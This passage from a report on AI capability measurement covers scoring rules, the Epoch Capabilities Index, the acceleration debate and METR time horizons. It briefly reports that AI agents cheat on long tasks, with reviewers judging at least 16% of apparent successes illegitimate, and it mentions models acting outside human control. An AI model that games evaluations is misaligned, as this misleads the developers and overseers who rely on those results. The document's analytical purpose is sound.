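People and models also find different questions hard. Human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across question types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models were weak at counting objects. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) found a similar mismatch in Vietnamese school exams. Candidates averaged 4.78 out of 10 on the 2025 mathematics exam, their hardest, and the model Qwen3.5-27B scored a perfect 10. A developer therefore can't judge how near a model is to a threshold by how hard people would find the remaining tasks.

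For a misuse threshold, a model's best attempt often matters most, because an attacker can try many times and discard the failures. If a model writes a working attack on a computer system in 5% of attempts, 50 independent attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. This strategy depends on each attempt taking little time and money, and on success being easy to recognise. Breaking into a computer usually meets both conditions, but making a pathogen may not, because each attempt could take weeks in a laboratory.

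A threshold for delegated work depends more on a model's worst performance. Suppose a company lets an AI run experiments unsupervised, and a project fails if any of its 20 decisions is wrong. A model that gets each decision right 97% of the time will complete only 54% of such projects. Checks can catch some mistakes, but a person or another model has to do them.

A single-try score can thus understate the danger from misuse and overstate how far a company can rely on the same model. A saturated test also stays useful for somewhat longer if models must succeed on every try. Across all 18 models, the rate of at least one success in 16 tries ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the rate of success on all 16 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

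### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Benchmark scores sometimes stay near zero for years and then shoot up. The marking rule alone can produce this pattern, even though it may suggest that abilities can appear without warning. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each one right regardless of how it does on the others. Its chance of completing the whole task is its success rate per step raised to the tenth power.

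| Success rate per step | Average score with partial credit | Score if every step must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

When the success rate per step rises from 80% to 95%, the all-or-nothing score rises from 11% to 60%. The earlier improvement from 50% to 70% was larger but hardly shows in the last column.

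Many real marking rules fall between these two. In one part of the Vietnamese exams, each question has four statements to judge. Getting three right earns 0.50 points rather than 0.75, so the fourth is worth as much as the first three together. ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline number of moves by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that needs ten times as many moves earns 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. A model that solved every level would get those scores if it needed about 3.6 times and about 1.3 times as many moves as the human baseline, respectively.

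Squaring may therefore have exaggerated the jump between July and September, but it can't explain the whole jump. OpenAI says that on one of the games, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels, so at least some of the failures came from the surrounding software.

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every sudden jump in benchmark results. Du and colleagues found sudden improvements once pretraining loss fell below certain levels, and these also appeared on a continuous measure. Some abilities do seem to appear abruptly, although a steep curve on an all-or-nothing measure is poor evidence that they do.

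For some dangers, all-or-nothing marking is also appropriate. An attacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to shut down a power station does not shut it down. In such cases the danger can rise suddenly even if the underlying skill improves steadily, and partial credit is useful mainly because it can warn of the rise.

Suppose a developer will act once a model can complete the ten-step task half the time, and the success rate per step has risen from 70% to 80% in the past year. Completing the task half the time takes a success rate of about 93% per step, which the model will reach in 16 months if it keeps gaining ten points a year. Over the past year, the all-or-nothing score has risen from 3% to 11%, and extending that rise in a straight line would put the threshold about five years away.

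Partial credit can also give a false alarm. If a model always succeeds at the first nine steps of a ten-step task and always fails at the tenth, it scores 90% with partial credit but never completes the task. Testers can avoid this by recording the success rate for each step and watching the lowest.

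## Indexes that combine many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful only while models score between its floor and saturation. A series of increasingly hard benchmarks could track progress for much longer, if scores on one can be compared with scores on the next. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho and colleagues developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind and also used it for their estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

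### Linking models that never took the same test

The ECI borrows its statistics from education, where examiners use item response theory to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha(C - D)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ is the benchmark's slope. The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

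The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on this scale, 145.4, but very different slopes:

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| **Points needed to go from 20% to 80%** | **About 35** | **About 13** |

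At the recent rate of about 14 points a year, the best models would take two and a half years to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 11 months on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains the trade-off in test design. Questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive over a narrow range of ability. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

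The formula can compare model A, which took only an old test, with model B, which took only a new one, if a third model, M, took both. Suppose for simplicity that both tests have a slope of 0.1, so a model's capability is 10 points above a test's difficulty if it scores 73% and 10 points below if it scores 27%. M scores 73% on the old test and 27% on the new one, so the new test is 20 points harder. A scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. B scores 73% on the new test, so its capability is 10 points above that test's difficulty and 30 points above A's capability.

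In practice nobody knows the slopes beforehand, and any one linking model might be unusually good at one of the tests. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the whole table of results. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, well away from the floor and from saturation.

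The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues used a different convention, which put GPT-5 at 2.65.

A ten-point lead also means different things on different tests. It multiplies the ratio of marks gained to marks lost by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. In chess, by contrast, a given rating lead implies the same odds whoever the opponent is.

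### How the assumed curve sets the distances

The ECI can be an interval scale even though its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. But the equal steps depend on using the logistic curve, and other curves would space the same models differently.

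Suppose one model improves from 50% to 73% on a test and another improves from 95% to 99%. The table shows how much capability each model gained under three possible curves. Each curve has its own units, so only the ratio between the two gains is comparable across rows.

| Assumed curve | Gain from 50% to 73% | Gain from 95% to 99% | Second gain divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
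| Normal (based on the bell curve) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.1 |
| Straight line, cut off at 0% and 100% | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The improvement near the top is much larger than the other on the logistic curve, but less than a fifth as large on the straight line. Ho and colleagues tried both curves and found that they predicted held-out scores about equally well, so benchmark results alone give little reason to prefer either.

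The choice affects the gap between two particular models more than the overall trend. Gregory Lewis accepts this, although he doubts that the ECI has meaningful intervals. Replacing every score with the model's rank removes all information about distances, yet the ranks still correlate at about 0.97 with the original scores. Lewis sees a bigger problem in the formula, which gives every benchmark a curve of the same shape and can only shift or stretch it. On every test, from geography to programming, the formula assumes that going from 50% to 73% is the same gain as going from 73% to 88%. Without that assumption, the data would still support a ranking of models but not the distances between them.

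Schools have a similar problem when they link tests for different ages to measure how much children learn each year. Depending on the method, the gaps between pupils can appear to widen or narrow as they get older. Human tests may also have hundreds of questions and thousands of test-takers, while the ECI has a few dozen benchmarks, each reduced to a single score, and a couple of hundred models.

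### The record so far

The table lists some models that had the highest ECI when they came out. The figures are from Epoch AI, and the last is from its newsletter of 11 November 2026.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
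| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | – |

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Among models without this training, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's trend line, based on data available on 1 September 2026, predicted a best score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of the trend line.

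The intervals are wide compared with the pace of progress. Claude Fable 5's interval covers more than six points, or over five months of improvement at the usual rate, and overlaps heavily with GPT-5.5 Pro's. The index therefore can't reliably rank models that are close together, although a developer needs a ranking to decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, but by November Epoch AI was giving 169, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress. A threshold set at a particular ECI would need to specify the version of the index, because otherwise a model could cross it without changing.

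Lee's breakdown also shows that a model can lead on the general index but trail in a particular field. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates these separate scores by keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimating the models' capability from tests in one field.

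A separate version for cybersecurity includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out. It should be the better indicator for a threshold on cyberattacks, because a model can't raise its score by improving at mathematics, but a narrower index is based on fewer tests.

Even the general index covers only what benchmarks test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A high score is good evidence that a model will do well on other tests, but it doesn't establish that the model can replace the people who do the work.

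Developers could also raise their scores by training for the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results at least one leading company had publicised with benchmarks whose results none had publicised. Models scored higher on the publicised ones by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance. The result is only mildly reassuring, because publicity is a rough guide to which benchmarks companies train for.

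### The dispute over 2024

The sharpest change in the index is a speed-up around April 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that growth in the best score rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The estimate is based on 17 record-setting models. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation on random resamples of its data, the 90% intervals ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines fitted better than one in 80–90% of the resamples, depending on the statistical criterion. This is fairly good evidence that the index sped up, but the size and date of the change are quite uncertain.

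The usual explanation for the faster growth is reasoning models, but they arrived in September 2024, after that entire range. Epoch AI's method may account for the mismatch. It required the two lines to meet, so the fitted trend could change slope but not jump. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, the best-fitting change in slope would tend to come before the jump.

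Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves on four measures: the ECI, the length of tasks that models complete, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted each curve to earlier models and checked how well the curve predicted later ones. It found strong evidence of acceleration on the first three measures. The best fit was usually a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

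WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Epoch AI adds that the other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and RL works particularly well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

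Lewis proposes that some of the acceleration came from the tests themselves. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. They distinguish between models more sharply than the older tests do, with slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Epoch AI's formula should allow for this, because it estimates a slope for every benchmark. But the estimates depend on the assumed curve, and a statistical setting called regularisation pulls the slopes towards one another. When Lewis turned regularisation off, the slopes of the newer benchmarks were about twice as steep as those of the older ones.

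An invented example shows how this could produce an apparent acceleration. Suppose capability rises by a steady 10 points a year, but the old tests have a slope of 0.05 and the new ones a slope of 0.10. In one year, a model at the middle of the scale would improve from 50% to about 62% on an old test, or from 50% to 73% on a new one. If the fit wrongly gave both tests a slope of 0.05, the larger rise in score would translate into a capability gain of 20 points. Progress would therefore seem to double in the year testers switched to the new benchmarks. A smaller error in the slopes would produce a smaller apparent acceleration.

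The new tests may also have changed what the index measures. Adding many difficult coding and mathematics problems makes "general capability" depend more on the skills that reasoning models were trained to have. The tests and the models then shift toward those skills at the same time.

This is hard to avoid because people choose benchmarks to suit current models. Epoch AI looks for tests that are widely used and not yet saturated, but the supply depends on what today's models can nearly do and what researchers find interesting about those models. NOAA's scientists, by contrast, do not have to keep switching to new instruments as the carbon dioxide concentration changes.

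Ho and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by repeatedly leaving out a random selection. Annual growth stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units on their scale in 95% of the trials, around a central estimate of 0.55, so no small group of benchmarks was driving the trend. However, leaving benchmarks out at random can't reveal a bias that most of the newer ones share.

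Epoch AI's other measures don't rule out Lewis's explanation either. In the mathematics index, only one of the four benchmarks Lewis examined dates from before 2024, and its slope is 30–40% lower than those of the newer ones. The task-length measure also combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones, which Lewis argues separate models more sharply. WeirdML is a single test with a shallow slope, so Lewis would expect it to show no acceleration, and Epoch AI found none. But that result also fits Epoch AI's explanation that RL sped up progress mainly on the tasks it targeted.

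Both explanations could be partly right. RL raised scores even where pretraining loss barely changed, so a real speed-up in mathematics and coding is very plausible. The evidence that general capability began improving twice as fast is much weaker. Refitting the index with several curves would help show how much of the acceleration depends on the modelling. A better check would be to run old and new models on one broad test that wasn't designed with reasoning models in mind.

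### Using an index as an early warning

Epoch AI suggests that an index like this could give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. Ho and colleagues tested the idea on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. With a realistic amount of noise, their method detected the change within two to three months. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace had not changed.

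Suppose the pace of progress doubles in one of every ten periods checked, and the method always detects it. In 100 periods there would be 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method alongside other evidence to prompt further investigation. When they applied it to the real history of AI, they found a 1.95-fold speed-up in 2024, just short of the doubling they had chosen as the trigger.

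Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, includes internal benchmarks. Its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public ECI, and outsiders can't recalculate them because they don't have the internal results.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's previous trend. Anthropic estimated how much growth had sped up by drawing one line before a chosen model and another after it, and the estimate depended heavily on which model it chose.

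| Break placed at | Growth before (AECI points a year) | Growth after | Speed-up | Would a "twice as fast" rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times | Yes |

The growth rate before the break is almost the same in both rows. The results differ because the jump to Mythos Preview is spread over about four and a half months in one case and two months in the other. Both calculations are legitimate, and both rely mainly on a single model for the faster rate. A company bound by a rule to act when progress doubled could have chosen the break that let it carry on. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify in advance how to choose the break, how many models must follow it and what to do when the result is uncertain.

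Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. A line fitted to the company's leading models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above that line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The difference may be due to size because, according to leaked information, Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus. Moving to a larger model can raise the best score once without making later progress any faster.

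However, Opus 4.7 doesn't prove that the alarm was false. Because it scored below Mythos Preview, it set no record and doesn't affect the calculated speed-up. It also came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview would help Anthropic build later models faster. Anthropic credited the jump to human work but gave few details, so outsiders had little evidence besides the scores.

Later models provide better evidence. In June, Claude Fable 5 set a record on the public ECI but scored only about half a point above Epoch AI's trend line, which suggests that the pace had not quadrupled, at least among publicly available models. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the line, a jump much like Mythos Preview's. This could again be a single strong model or the start of faster growth, and the next few record-setting models should help show which.

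## The length of tasks AI can complete

An ECI score means little unless compared with other scores, whereas METR measures models in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert needs for the task. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian report that Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, compared METR's chart of time horizons with the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, and suggested that it could play the same role for AI risk. They point out that the chart shows a statistical estimate, not a direct measurement of a physical quantity.

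### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and rewriting a financial program to run 30 times faster on graphics chips takes 8 hours.

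METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and software marks the results. METR fits this curve to them:

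$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. With base-2 logarithms, $\log h - \log t$ is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6 per doubling:

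| Length of task | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 3 doublings shorter | 86% |
| 1 hour | 2 doublings shorter | 77% |
| 4 hours | None | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1 doubling longer | 35% |
| 16 hours | 2 doublings longer | 23% |

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so $\beta(\log h - \log t)$ has to equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, or a factor of about 5, so the model's 80% horizon is 48 minutes. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 71 seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50% horizons. METR does not report 99% horizons, because a few broken tasks could change them greatly.

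A 4-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore help an attacker much less than a 50% success rate suggests.

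### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240) from 2019 to early 2025. METR has since revised its tasks and its estimates for many models. The table gives some of its figures.

| Release | Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – |
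| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

METR (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. This lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different things.

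Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of this suite. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it gave the model's horizon as "at least" 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents an updated suite that adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

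Even people close to the measurements had expected slower growth. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Models reached about 40 hours, a full working week, months before the end of the year, although METR measured them on a different set of tasks.

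### Why people want to set thresholds in hours

Task length has a true zero and a familiar unit, the hour. Most people can picture an AI system that completes a month of somebody's work without help, but few could say what an ECI of 180 would mean for the world. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) marks its projections at a workday of 8 hours, a workweek of 40, a workmonth of 167 and a workyear of 2,000. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a "common currency" for comparing very different tasks.

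Longer tasks also test whether a model can carry out many steps in sequence, which matters for autonomy. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle with this more than with any single step. A model that can keep a long project on course is closer to doing research unsupervised, or to acting for long periods outside human control, than one that can only answer hard questions.

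Exponential growth also limits how far a consistent measurement error can shift a forecast. If every horizon in the table were twice as long as the true one, a forecast of when models would reach a month of work would be one doubling time too early. Kwa and colleagues made this argument about errors as large as a factor of 10. Such an error would shift the date by nearly two years at their original rate, or by about 14 months at 131 days per doubling.

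The rate matters more over longer periods. Kwa and colleagues projected from their trend that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours on its release in September 2026, a one-month horizon was then about two doublings away. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will reach it in spring 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in that projection.

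### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can mark the results. Much real work has none of these features, and its success may depend on other people's opinions. Automatic marking also favours models trained with reinforcement learning.

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. However, even the messier tasks had to suit automatic marking, so the comparison leaves out much of the work people worry about most.

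METR's November update includes tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at evaluation design. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

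*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that AI models can complete far longer tasks on METR's suite than in real work. Naam used ECI scores to estimate how long a task each model should complete 80% of the time on the suite, then compared the results with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the best models in September 2026, the estimate for METR's suite was 26.7 hours.

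Part of this gap may come from the choice of 80%. Some real assignments are impossible as written. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If a quarter were impossible, it could never reach 80%, however short the tasks. Naam's estimates also rely on converting ECI scores into hours, including for horizons longer than the old suite could measure. A 33-fold gap is still too large to ignore. A developer that set a threshold at a week on METR's tasks could cross it while its staff still had to check most of its models' work.

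The relation between task length and difficulty also varies between fields. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete grew exponentially at similar rates in several other fields, but the lengths themselves differed greatly. On one set of video-understanding tasks, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. A horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence of how close AI is to a threshold for biological weapons.

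### Whose hours count

The same job can take one person an hour and another a day. Kwa and colleagues tested this on real changes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, largely because they had to learn how it worked. AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

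METR therefore compares its task lengths with the time a new employee or freelancer would need. If the same ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times held for longer tasks, a contractor's 40-hour week would be 2 to 8 hours of work for a maintainer who knew the project. Measuring tasks in maintainers' hours would delay the date when models reach any given horizon by 10 to 18 months, if the horizon doubles every 131 days. A threshold such as "a month of work" therefore needs to specify how well the worker knows the project.

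METR averages only the times of successful attempts, which can also make a hard task look shorter than it is, because the people who would have taken longest gave up or failed. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts lengthened models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

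The doubling time moved by less than 10% in all of these tests, because an error that multiplies every task's estimated length by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the longest tasks would look too short, and horizons would appear to grow more slowly than they do.

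### Why long tasks are scarce

The January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. Across the whole suite, 29% of tasks had no usable measured time. Cotra gives these missing measurements as one reason not to take Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon literally. Cotra's other reason is that the model had nearly saturated the suite, so its horizon depended on a few tasks.

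Measuring much longer tasks would be very expensive, and models would continue to improve in the meantime. METR typically has about four people attempt each task. A 167-hour task would therefore require 668 hours of work, and four such tasks would take more time than all the human attempts in the original study. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks in that study failed, so METR might need twice as many people to get four usable times.

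A long task cannot be made by combining shorter ones. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A month-long task has to be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Designing one that software can mark is difficult, and a long task gives an agent more opportunities to cheat. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than 8 hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate.

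*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, which uses models' performance on tasks to predict how long people would take to complete them. It calibrates these predictions on tasks with known human times, then applies the method to tasks that nobody has timed. This could work within the range of task lengths METR has measured. Outside that range, nobody can check the calibration, and the method partly assumes the relation between length and difficulty that a time horizon is supposed to measure.

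Because there are so few long tasks, a model's score can fall when it does better on short ones. According to Gregory Lewis, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon would fall by about 25% if its failures on short tasks were changed to successes. METR fits a curve with a single slope to tasks lasting from seconds to days. Perfect results on the short tasks make the best-fitting curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length, even though the model did no worse on any long task. Measuring a threshold near the top of the scale would require enough long tasks that results on short ones didn't determine whether a model had crossed it.

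### Is twice as long twice as capable?

Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If capability is proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute increase between them is a larger gain in capability than AI had made in its entire earlier history, from the first computers to reasoning models. Lewis considers this absurd for a single model update.

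That comparison is uncertain because the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. On the 80% horizon, the gain was only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But any quantity that doubles gains more in its latest doubling than in all its previous history. If the trend is exponential, the literal reading therefore leads to the same conclusion every few months, whichever models are involved.

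Lewis prefers to read the scale logarithmically, so that each doubling counts as an equal step. The horizon doubled about 13 times from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, and 1.3 times from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. On this scale, the latest update was about a tenth as large as the progress of the previous six years, which is still a lot for less than three months.

In METR's formula, doubling the time horizon $h$ adds $\beta$ to the log-odds of success on every task, whether the horizon was 5 minutes or 5 hours. With a $\beta$ of 0.6, each doubling multiplies the odds by about 1.8. The share of METR's tasks that models complete rises by roughly six percentage points per doubling, partly because METR chose tasks whose lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A chart of plain scores therefore looks much like a chart of horizons on that scale.

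Lewis attributes the exponential growth to the time people need, which rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult can recall the answer to a simple multiplication faster than a child can work it out, but may need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics finishes in an afternoon. Yet few people would say that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. Studies of human test-taking fit this explanation, since completion times usually follow a lognormal distribution, in which people and tasks differ by multiples. If Lewis is right, a model's time horizon would grow exponentially even if the model itself improved only steadily.

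The literal reading is more plausible when people care about the amount of work rather than intelligence. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that completes jobs twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful. Long projects also cannot always be divided. Three runs by a model that manages 4-hour tasks do not add up to one 12-hour task if each step depends on the last, so a longer horizon lets users delegate whole projects that the weaker model could not complete. Lewis partly agrees but doubts that usefulness follows so directly from the horizon, because a model with an 8-hour horizon on METR's tasks cannot necessarily do a day's work in a real job.

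Equal steps on a logarithmic scale are not quite equal in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian used METR's results for 26 models to estimate how difficulty changes with task length, rather than assuming a fixed relationship. Their curve was close to a straight line over most of the logarithmic scale but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results better than METR's formula did on tasks that were not used to fit it. Nobody knows whether the curve flattens again among tasks that take weeks. If it does, a model that reached that stretch could suddenly appear to jump towards a threshold.

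As with test scores, the choice of scale matters mainly for predicting when a model will cross a threshold. If the time horizon grew from Opus 4.6's level by 426 minutes every two and a half months, repeating that model's gain, it would reach 167 hours in about four and a half years. If it doubled every 131 days, it would get there in 16 months. METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line. This is a good reason to plan for the earlier date, whether or not a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable.

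## Cost, price and revenue

A time horizon measures the hours a person would need for a task but leaves out what the AI's attempt costs. Dollars are an attractive unit for measuring AI because they have a true zero and everybody uses them, but "the cost of AI" can mean four different things: what a developer pays to train a model, what users pay for a fixed level of performance, what a task costs when AI does it instead of a person, and what all users pay in total. Training runs have become more expensive while the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen, so a chart of "AI costs" could rise or fall depending on which cost it shows.

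### What a training run costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{F \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

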